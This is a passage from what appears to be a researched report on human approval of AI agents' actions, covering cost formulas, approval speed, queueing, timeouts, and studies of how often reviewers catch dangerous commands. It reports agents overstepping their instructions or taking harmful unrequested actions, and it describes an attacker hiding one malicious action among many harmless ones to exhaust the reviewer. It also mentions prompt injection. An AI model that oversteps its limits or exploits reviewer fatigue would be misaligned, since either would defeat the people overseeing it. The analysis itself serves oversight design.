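In all three cases, safety is highest when the reviewer sees only some of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline in reliability and is not a finding about real reviewers.

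But fatigue alone would not produce the peak. Even the exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions, so withholding requests at random would only reduce the number caught. Withholding helps because the guard's scores, though weak, lead it to withhold safe actions more often than dangerous ones. An organisation with no reliable way to pick out safe actions can't assume that asking for approval less often will make it safer.

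The percentages are a poor guide to practice for other reasons too. Two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, compared with 0.2% in the worked example, so the best share to send to a person in ordinary work is probably far lower than 64%. The formula also has no term for rest, so in it 125 requests tire the reviewer as much over a fortnight as over an hour. It also starts her with perfect accuracy, which Anthropic's testers did not have.

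Turan also simulates an attacker who wears the reviewer out with harmless actions and hides one malicious action among them. Sending the reviewer fewer actions delays this attack but doesn't prevent it. If the guard sends her 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. By 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time under either policy.

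### Where the idea comes from

These mechanisms, which Turan doesn't claim to have invented, come from research on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and on when a classifier should leave a case to someone else.

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, and assigned separate costs to errors, rejections and correct readings. Under Chow's rule, the machine rejects a case when the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold. If correct answers cost nothing, it should reject when the chance of an error times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejection. This is the break-even formula with a catch rate of 100%. Factory inspection has a similar rule, which also assumes that inspectors miss nothing. Baudin (2017) reports that W. Edwards Deming, the writer on quality control, recommended inspecting every part when the defective share exceeds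 the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one.

Later work, called "learning to defer", trains the system to estimate whether the person would do better than the machine. Without a limit on workload, an expert who is better than everyone else gets every case, as Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system sets a capacity for each expert and treats some errors as more costly than others. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in fraud-detection tests, although the nine fraud analysts were synthetic.

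Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, modelled a person whose accuracy first improves as she warms up and then declines with each case. Their system considers her workload before giving her another case, and it outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy. These people were also simulated. Mou and colleagues instead track whether the expert's recent answers were correct, which avoids assuming a particular fatigue curve. Tracking correctness would be difficult at an approval gate, because the organisation may not learn for months, if ever, that an approval was a mistake.

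### Where the formula fails

For a new kind of action, nobody knows p or L, and the answer is very sensitive to both. If p is ten times higher than the organisation thinks, the break-even loss is ten times lower. Similarly, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. For an agent, this would mean separate limits for refunds, emails and deletions, which seems sensible anyway because their error rates differ.

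An organisation can use past experience to estimate p, but this takes many actions. If 1,500 similar actions have run without harm, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.2%, provided that conditions haven't changed and it would have noticed any harm. Refusals are a misleading measure of p, because the more harmful actions reviewers miss, the safer the agent looks. With a true p of 0.2% and a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers would refuse harmful actions in only 0.027% of requests. An organisation that mistook this figure for p would calculate a break-even loss of about $541,000 instead of $73,500.

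Selective testing can provide better estimates. *agent-risk* (2026) combines logs with reruns from chosen points in an agent's work, and its estimates of the probability of harm came within 0.015 of those from matched live runs. It also covers agents that try again after a refusal. Counting every refusal as a stop would have led to approving a gate that failed the same test in live runs. The d in the formula should therefore be the share of harms the gate prevents, which can be lower than the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses.

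Until an organisation has such data, asking for approval by default seems best. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) describes "novelty rejection", in which a model declines to answer when a case is too unlike its training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends more scrutiny for actions that an agent has not taken before in the same context. The extra requests should become rarer as the organisation gathers data.

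Comparing a review's cost with the expected loss can mislead when the risk is a rare catastrophe, even if the estimates are right. If an action has a one-in-100-million chance of destroying a company worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $10, so a $20 review doesn't pay. But if the company's agents take 10,000 such actions a day, the chance of ruin is about 3.6% a year. Expected loss is a reasonable guide when gains and losses even out over time, but a bankrupt company has no later gains to offset its loss.

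One remedy is to limit the probability of a serious loss as well as the expected loss. The rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that rely on stored information, lets an action proceed only if both are low enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly caps the probability of severe loss. But a one-in-100-million risk would pass almost any limit on a single action, so the company also needs a limit on the total risk over a year. Reviewers could not realistically review 10,000 actions a day, so the company would do better to remove the agent's access to anything that could ruin the business.

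An organisation that counts only its own losses leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose a mistaken email could expose the order histories of 2,000 customers. The shop expects to spend $5,000 on complaints, while the harm to each customer is equivalent to $50, or $100,000 in total. If the shop counted only its own costs, it would let the email go without approval under the $11,100 limit, even though the total harm is far above that limit. The same thing happens inside a company when one team bears the delay and another would suffer the damage, as with the engineer and the finance department that needed orders-old. The team that wants the action therefore shouldn't set L alone.

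Even a complete sum doesn't settle whether the organisation is entitled to impose the risk. In the formula, a large enough benefit to the shop could outweigh the harm to its customers, even though they never agreed to the exchange.

Some legal duties apply even when a review costs more than the errors it prevents. When the EU's two-person check on remote biometric identification takes effect, for example, the organisations it covers won't be able to skip the second person to save money. *Proactive Service Agents* treats permission similarly: an agent that doesn't know whether it is authorised may ask but may not act, however large the expected benefit. Other rules allow trade-offs, such as the US federal waiver for cases where compliance would increase risks overall. Even where the law requires a review, the formula can still help an organisation decide how much to spend on doing it well,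 and which lower-value requests to stop sending to the same reviewer.

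## How fast should approvals be, and what does it take to keep that promise?

How fast an approval should be depends on how much harm the delay does. An engineer who can do nothing until someone approves her agent's next step loses paid time, but a delay does almost no harm when the agent has other work to do. A fix for a crashed checkout page may be needed within minutes. A customer waiting for an $8,000 refund probably won't care whether the shop approved it at ten o'clock or at two.

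Organisations often express the approval speed they want as a service-level target, a promise to decide a stated share of requests within a stated time. Whether approvers can keep that promise depends mostly on how many requests arrive, how long each review takes and when approvers are at work.

### How to write a target

"Approvals within an hour" is too vague to measure. A measurable target would require approvers to decide 95% of elevated-tier requests within one hour, counting only time between 9:00 and 17:00 on weekdays. The clock starts when the request enters the queue and stops when someone approves or refuses it. A backup approver takes over any request still open after 40 minutes.

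The target measures the share of requests answered within an hour because an average can hide long waits. If nine requests take five minutes each and a tenth takes ten hours, the average is about 65 minutes, though no request took close to that long. But once a request has missed the hour, answering it soon no longer improves the share, so a busy approver scores better if she leaves it and turns to newer requests. A limit for late requests, such as one working day for every request, gives her a reason to go back to it.

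A response-time target also needs to define when the clock starts and stops. In software teams, a colleague often has to review a pull request before it is approved. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how long these reviews took at one company. It excluded automated replies when timing the first response, because a bot that answers within seconds would have made the wait for a reviewer look that short. For the same reason, an automatic "request received" shouldn't stop the clock on a request to approve an AI action. A refusal should stop it, because a target that counted only approvals would give reviewers a reason to approve.

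It is harder to decide whether the clock should pause while the approver waits for the requester to answer a question. If it does, an approver who is running late can stop it by asking something trivial, but if it doesn't, she gets blamed when the requester is slow to reply. The organisation can record the approver's share of the wait to judge whether it has enough approvers, and the total wait to tell teams what to expect.

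Drug regulators have used targets like this for decades. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was promising a decision on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) lists the times for three regulators.

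| Regulator | Ordinary review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FDA) | 300 days | 180 days |
| European Union (EMA) | 210 days | 150 days |
| Japan | 360 days | 270 days |

An application can exceed 100,000 pages, so these times are no guide to how long an action approval should take. They are a closer match for use approval, which also involves a large file on a product that many people may use. The separate, shorter time for urgent cases carries over to both. Urgency doesn't always follow risk. Deleting a live database is very risky but can usually wait until tomorrow, while locking a hacked administrator's account is also risky but can't wait. An organisation that sets one time for each risk tier will probably get one of these wrong.

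### Planning around a known wait

Suppose the engineer with the orders-old database knows that approvers decide 95% of requests within four working hours. Her agent can request approval for the deletion in the morning, clear out the test machines in the meantime and finish the job after lunch. If approvals usually take twenty minutes but sometimes take two days, her average wait may be shorter, but she can't tell whether to start something else or stay at her desk.

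A target also helps her decide how early to ask. Approvals go stale, so one obtained on Monday for a Thursday deletion is worth less than one obtained on Thursday morning. If she can rely on a four-hour wait, she has little reason to ask three days ahead.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of predictability matters. *Accelerate* (2019), a survey-based report from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that respondents with a clear process for approving changes were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. "Clear" meant that team members knew the steps from "submitted" to "accepted" for their typical changes and were confident of getting through them in a timely manner. DORA would prefer companies to give up formal approval by outside boards, but it reports that explaining the existing process better and helping teams through it improves performance even where the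 process stays formal.

The causal claim is stronger than the survey can support. Teams that deliver software well may find approvals predictable because their changes are small and rarely cause trouble. The definition also combines knowing the steps with trusting the timing, so the 1.8 figure doesn't isolate the effect of a time target. Still, publishing the steps and the usual wait takes so little effort that moderate evidence is enough to justify it.

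In its current guidance, DORA suggests measuring both how long changes wait for approval and how confident team members are that they can get changes through in time. The two may not match. Even if approvers answer 95% of requests within an hour, staff who remember last month's three-day wait will keep planning for three days.

### What a queue does to the promise

A simple model shows how much reviewing capacity a response-time target requires. Suppose one approver does nothing except review requests, in the order they arrive. A review takes ten minutes on average, though many are shorter and a few take over half an hour. Requests arrive at random, so three may come within five minutes and then none for an hour.

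If λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can complete μ per hour, the mean turnaround, including the review itself, is 1 / (μ − λ) hours. If reviews average ten minutes, μ is 6. The share of requests that take longer than t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). Both formulas assume review times follow an exponential distribution, the standard textbook choice for highly variable times.

| Requests per hour | Approvers | Mean turnaround | Share over one hour |
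|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 5 | One | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 5.5 | One | 2 hours | 61% |
| 5 | Two, with separate queues | 17 minutes | 3% |
| 5 | Two, sharing one queue | 12 minutes | 0.5% |

Five requests an hour take the approver 50 minutes to review, so she has time for all of them. But she can't save the other ten minutes for later. When several requests arrive together, she has little spare time to catch up, so everyone behind them waits.

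The reviewer can handle about three requests an hour and still decide 95% of them within an hour, but she then spends half her day waiting for work. Her manager will be tempted to fill that time with other tasks, and meeting the target would then depend on how readily she drops them when a request arrives. With a four-hour target, she could take about 5.25 requests an hour. She couldn't meet a half-hour target at any realistic load, because about 5% of reviews take longer than that even without a wait.

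A second approver may save more money than she costs. At five requests an hour, sharing the queue cuts the wait for each request by about 48 minutes, which saves about four hours of waiting for every hour she works. If she costs $100 an hour, she is worth hiring when an hour of waiting costs more than $25. Waiting will often cost that much when engineers are sitting idle, but seldom when agents have other tasks.

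Turnaround improves just as much if the original approver cuts her average review from ten minutes to six. The mean also falls to 12 minutes, with under 1% of requests taking more than an hour. A manager looking at a chart of approval times couldn't tell whether the team had hired a second approver or its only approver had started skimming. An organisation that sets a speed target therefore needs a separate check on the quality of the reviews.

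The model is only a rough guide. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the mean turnaround at five requests an hour would be 35 minutes instead of 60, so sending unusually long reviews to a specialist could shorten the wait for everyone else. Agents' requests may also be more bunched than the random arrivals the model assumes. An agent that finishes its plan and requests approval for ten steps at once creates 100 minutes of review work, even on an otherwise quiet day.

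### Nights, weekends and chains of approvers

A target set in working hours can hide a very long wait. If the working day starts at 9:00, an engineer who requests approval at 18:00 on Friday could wait 67 hours, until 13:00 on Monday, and the approver would still meet a four-hour target.

People who work office hours rarely request approval outside them, but agents can run all night. A 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, so if an agent's requests are spread evenly, about three-quarters arrive when no reviewer is working. One request every two hours between Friday at 17:00 and Monday at 9:00 leaves 32 in the queue. At ten minutes each, they take more than five hours to review, so some will miss even the Monday deadline.

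Keeping one approver on duty at all hours takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide to configuring agents with examples from factories, suggests cheaper arrangements, which are to have the platform notify someone on call or to restrict the agent's runs to staffed hours. Restricting the runs seems better for work that isn't urgent, because a person woken at three in the morning may answer within the hour but not be alert enough to judge a database migration.

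Each additional approver adds another chance of delay. Suppose three people must approve an action in turn, and each answers within an hour 95% of the time. If their delays are unrelated, all three are on time in 0.95³, or 86%, of cases. Raising that to 95% would require each person to answer on time in about 98.3% of cases. The real figure may be somewhat better than 86%, because a shared cause such as a public holiday can make all three late on the same request, rather than each late on a different one.

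The organisation also has to promise three hours instead of one. Asking all three people at the same time would bring the promise back to one hour, but the chance that somebody is late would stay the same, and the second and third approvers would spend time on requests that the first would have refused.

### When AI multiplies the requests

A study by He and colleagues tracks a review queue at a mid-sized software company during a large increase in AI-written work. The company had several hundred engineers and put no limits on their use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

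By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and about 90% of them were labeled as AI-authored. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. In the queue example, doubling the load from three to six requests an hour would use all of the approver's capacity, and the backlog would grow without limit.

The company avoided that outcome mainly by relying more on AI reviewers and less on human ones. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

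These changes affected the company's speed unevenly. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from first commit to merge, which includes some of the time spent writing the code. This rose to nearly 66 hours during 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a commented human review, it started at about 63 hours, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. A company that published only the overall figure could have reported that its approvals were getting faster, even though pull requests with a commented human review were still taking longer than before the surge. Targets should therefore cover human and automated decisions separately.

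AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month, after adjustment for size. He and colleagues call this a correlation, because the changes labeled as AI-authored may be more complex in ways they couldn't measure. The elapsed time can also include hours when nobody was reading. But if each review did take 20% more of the approver's time, mean turnaround at three requests an hour would rise from 20 minutes to 30, and the share of requests taking over an hour would rise from 5% to 14%.

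The study covers one unusually enthusiastic company, so the load may grow more slowly elsewhere. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that reversed earlier ones, but they note that this measure misses many defects. They recommend planning capacity for reviewing changes as well as writing them, setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a person. The last recommendation matters most for an organisation about to set a time target. If it adds agents without adding approvers, it will have to review fewer changes or review them less thoroughly to meet that target, and it is better to decide which in advance.

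### When nobody answers

Even a well-staffed queue will leave some requests unanswered, and the timeout rule then determines what the agent does. On HiveMQ's platform, "continue" runs the action as if a person had approved it, "skip" passes over it in the current cycle of work, and "reject" cancels it. In the example settings in HiveMQ's guide, the agent continues a "supervised" action after five minutes without an answer and rejects a "controlled" action, such as deleting records, after ten.

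If nobody has chosen a timeout rule, the platform defaults to "continue" after five minutes. The guide describes a controlled action as one that never runs without explicit approval, but it also tells users to set "reject" for controlled actions, so the label alone may not be enough. An administrator who selects the controlled setting should also set "reject" and then test the agent by leaving a request unanswered.

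A short timeout combined with "continue" is risky because the agent would often act while the approver was still reading. In the queue example, even if she were free whenever a request arrived, 61% of her reviews would take longer than five minutes and 37% longer than ten. The longest reviews are also likely to be the difficult ones, so the rule would tend to release the actions that most needed her judgment.

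Going ahead when nobody responds is best seen as giving notice with a chance to object. That is reasonable for small actions that are easy to undo, such as changing when an internal alert goes off. HiveMQ suggests it for overnight runs, but only if running the action without approval is acceptable.

Rejecting a request when nobody answers is usually right for high-impact actions, but HiveMQ's own example shows an exception. An agent detects that a production line making brake parts has failed its quality checks and asks to stop it. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the platform rejects the request and the line keeps running. Stopping the line needs approval because it is expensive, but continuing to make faulty brake parts could be much worse. Before making rejection the default, the organisation has to consider what happens if the agent does nothing.

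Escalation suits the large middle group. If the main approver answers in time for 90% of requests and a backup does so for 90% of the rest, only 1% miss the deadline. The backup will catch fewer if both people are often busy at the same time, such as in shared meetings. The backup also needs enough time for a proper review, so a request with a one-hour limit should reach them well before the hour is up. The rule still needs a final step for requests that neither person answers.

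| Action | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Small and easily undone, such as changing an internal alert | Go ahead and tell the owner |
| Elevated tier, such as an $8,000 refund | Escalate to a backup, then refuse |
| Restricted tier, such as dropping a production table | Refuse, even if one of two required approvers has agreed |
| Urgent and protective, such as stopping a faulty production line | Escalate within minutes, then take a safe step agreed in advance |

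The timeout should also fit how often the agent runs. HiveMQ warns that a timeout longer than the interval between runs lets requests from several cycles queue up. An agent that checks a machine every five minutes and waits up to ten minutes for an answer could ask about the same fault two or three times.

HiveMQ recommends "reject" as the timeout default for actions that require a recorded human decision, because a timeout is then recorded as a refusal. The log should still mark it as a timeout. If a fifth of requests expire because the approver is on holiday, counting them as refusals will overstate how often she rejects requests.

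### The case against deadlines

A deadline can shorten the wait by making the review worse. The best-known evidence comes from the FDA, which has had review deadlines since a 1992 law. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found, according to Cohen and colleagues' summary, that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once on sale than drugs approved at other times.

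Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, who worked at the FDA, disputed the finding in a reply the year it was published. Cohen and colleagues cite that reply and a 2017 paper by Schick and colleagues as challenges to the finding's robustness.

A later study found a similar pattern in 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) reports that safety events were 1.90 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05, so the effect could be quite small or very large. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports 123 safety events over a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Three were withdrawals, and the rest were prominent new warnings or safety notices.

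Difficult applications could produce the same pattern even if reviewers didn't rush. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches, and it is more likely to cause harm whatever the reviewers do. In the 2017 study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others (a ratio of 0.46), which fits this explanation. If speed alone were the danger, those drugs should have had the most safety events.

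Cohen and colleagues provide better evidence of rushing, because they looked at dates that have no official significance. In their data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of drug approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. The rise before Lunar New Year appeared only in Asia. Drugs approved in these periods had significantly more reported adverse effects, including deaths.

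The researchers checked whether the drugs approved in December were harder cases. After accounting for disease, market size and priority status, they found no sign that these drugs were more novel or had spent longer under review. They attribute the pattern to officials trying to finish pending work before a break. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure, since widely used drugs generate more of them, but the calendar pattern is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

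Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials in a hurry approve instead of refusing because everyone can see the number of approvals immediately, while the harm may take years to appear. Someone approving AI actions on a Friday afternoon is in much the same position. The engineer who wants an answer is sending her messages, and the finance department won't look for any harm until the end of the quarter.

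Delay also harms people, and reviews got much faster under the deadlines. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the 1992 law to 9.9 months after another law in 2012. Patients who needed those drugs got them sooner. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure the benefits of earlier access and don't claim that faster review did more harm than good. The 1992 law also let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, so a manager who copies the deadline without funding reviewers is copying only part of the policy.

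Unlike an AI gate, drug review takes months and involves teams of specialists. But an organisation can check its own log for the same problem by comparing refusal rates early and late in the permitted time. Difficult requests should take longer and deserve more refusals, so if approvers refuse less often in the last few minutes before the deadline, they are probably rushing.

Some of the pressure is avoidable. An approver who gives a reason should be able to take more time without the delay counting against her. The organisation can use the target to judge how well it staffs the queue instead of ranking individuals. Cohen and colleagues also propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved during busy periods get a second review before final approval. The organisation could handle an AI's request to delete a database in the same way, by disabling the database first, keeping the data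 for a week, and having someone fresh review the last-minute approvals on Monday morning.

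## Does the person who signs off catch the dangerous action?

A timely approval gives little protection if the approver would have approved anything. The most direct evidence on whether people refuse dangerous actions comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that its automated reviewer would become the default in Claude Code.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Each worked in an environment built for the study and answered an AI agent's permission prompts. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

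Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, and the break-even calculations use that catch rate. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Its catch rate stayed flat through long sessions, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like approval fatigue, in which reviewers pay less attention as they handle more requests, most of them harmless. But fatigue can explain only part of the result. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the catch rate would have been very low even if nobody had tired. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If people who click quickly were more likely to see it late, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

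Adding a person to the automated reviewer would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's. The commands it missed seem to have been hard for people to spot too.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

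The testers had little reason to be careful. The code wasn't theirs, and a tester who recognised the danger may have approved the command anyway because she knew the environment was disposable. An engineer whose own database was at stake would probably check more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which often makes people more careful.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether some testers are consistently better than others at catching them. The average across all 1,053 testers is precise to about two percentage points, but it would be the same whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and refuses anything dangerous or every tester notices one dangerous command in seven. An organisation could raise its catch rate by choosing its approvers better only in the first case.

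Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and designed the comparison, so it had an interest in people scoring badly. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, finds it easy to believe that constant requests for confirmation make people careless, but he notes that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack the agent.

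The automated reviewer did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions during employees' work, and it missed 17%. Some of those actions were included because an employee had refused them, so the company's own engineers do catch some. Anthropic said the reviewer does not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and the August announcement still advises users to review such changes themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people respond when prompts keep interrupting them, and careful review may differ from that.

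Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

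Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants reasonably allowed. Leaving it out raises the share blocked to about 68%.

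Expert reviewers can also miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task. Yan's participants also saw something objectionable every two or three prompts. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the "prevalence effect", in which people looking for something rare answer "no" more often and miss more of it. Dangerous actions may be rarer at a real gate than in any of these studies. Until it has tested its own approvers, an organisation with long coding sessions should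 therefore expect a figure closer to Anthropic's than to Yan's.

### What an approval rate can show

An organisation that has never tested its approvers may have only their approval rate to judge them by. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%.

Careful reviewers also approve most requests when almost all of them are harmless, so a high approval rate isn't enough to show inattention. If 0.2% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all requests. Out of 1,000 requests, two would be harmful, and users who approve 97% would refuse 30. You can't tell from the approval rate whether those 30 include the two harmful ones.

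The true share of harmful requests is unknown, but serious ones are probably rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, and judged 0.8% irreversible. In the same study, experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between messages), compared with 5% for new users. Some people who approve nearly everything may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That works for file edits, but a quick deletion would be finished before they could stop it.

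Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic, so they are willing to say no to the agent. But they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design or changing their minds. The 39% figure shows that people read plans, but not how many dangerous ones they catch.

People also approve actions for different reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely practitioners monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue.

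### Do reviewers get more lenient over time?

Researchers can use code review records to follow the same people for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests that coding agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had handled at least ten. A review could approve the change, ask for revisions or only comment, so a review without an approval wasn't necessarily a refusal.

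The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their last tenth. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so reviewers could easily have taken longer to respond while reading less.

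Yu and colleagues think this pattern best fits habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They also consider whether reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, or may have approved more because of a growing backlog.

Several checks count against simpler explanations. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so the later ones weren't obviously easier to review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The increase was also more closely related to how many of the agents' pull requests a reviewer had handled than to the date. If steady improvement in the agents had caused it, the date should have mattered more, although experience and date are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience over time.

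The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks. Yu and colleagues stress that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, so the same link would appear if the code had improved and everyone had read it as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of the code's quality, so they can't rule out that better code had earned the reviewers' trust. The study does show that reviewers' standards or habits can shift noticeably within seven months, so a catch rate that an organisation measured in January may no longer hold in August.

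### What committees catch

Some organisations with older approval gates have records of what went wrong after approval. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards, one of the main controls on "major" changes, approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none all year.

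Some approved changes still caused incidents. Firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, and 3.8% of them caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA questioned how effective the boards were as a check, and suggested that many may work more like "flight control", scheduling changes so that they don't conflict.

One objection is that major changes are riskier to begin with. Firms call a change major because they expect it to be dangerous or have a large impact, and the firms in the review blamed the incidents on complexity and the difficulty of splitting such changes into smaller pieces. Without a board, the rate might have been 3.8% or 8%.

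The approval rate also doesn't measure what share of bad changes a board catches. Suppose a board sees 100 major changes and rejects ten, and 3.8% of the other 90 fail, which is about three failures. The board caught about 10% of the bad changes if the ten it rejected were no worse than the rest, and about 75% if all ten would have failed. The FCA's figures are consistent with both cases, because nobody knows how many of the rejected changes would have failed.

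A board can also prevent failures without rejecting anything. An engineer who has to defend a change in front of senior colleagues may test it more thoroughly, or drop a bad idea before anyone sees it. This benefit probably carries over poorly to AI agents, because an agent won't run extra tests before asking for approval unless someone has built that into its instructions or training.

DORA's 2019 survey research looked more directly at failures and found no evidence that a more formal, external approval process was associated with a lower share of failed changes. It did find support for the idea that slow approval can make things worse, because teams save up their work and release it in large batches, which do more damage when they fail. DORA also argues that members of an approval board who are far from the work may not understand what a change will do.

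*The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, similarly reports from separate research that sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, had no correlation with the failure rate, system availability or business results. But effective change management in general correlated strongly with availability. Forrester objects to people citing DORA's work as proof that change control is useless, because that research compared central approval with local approval and did not test having no approval at all. The FCA likewise found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes than firms with newer arrangements.

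These findings are all correlations, and the cause could run the other way. DORA lists adding heavier approvals after an outage as a common mistake, so firms with unreliable systems may end up with more approval boards. That would hide any good the boards did. None of these studies randomly assigned some changes to a board and others to a colleague, which would test whether boards help.

Still, if outside boards caught a large share of dangerous changes, at least one of these studies would probably have shown some sign of it. An organisation that wants an agent's work reviewed has better reason to choose a reviewer who knows the system than to convene a committee.

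### What raises the catch rate

Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests sending reviewers fewer requests. Reviewers who stayed as alert as the testers were early in a session would catch about three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did after 50 prompts, but they would still miss most of them.

Filtering out harmless requests also makes harmful ones a larger share of what the reviewer sees. If one request in 500 is harmful and a filter removes 90% of the harmless ones, about one in 51 of the remaining requests is harmful. This should weaken the prevalence effect, but it is unclear by how much at such low rates.

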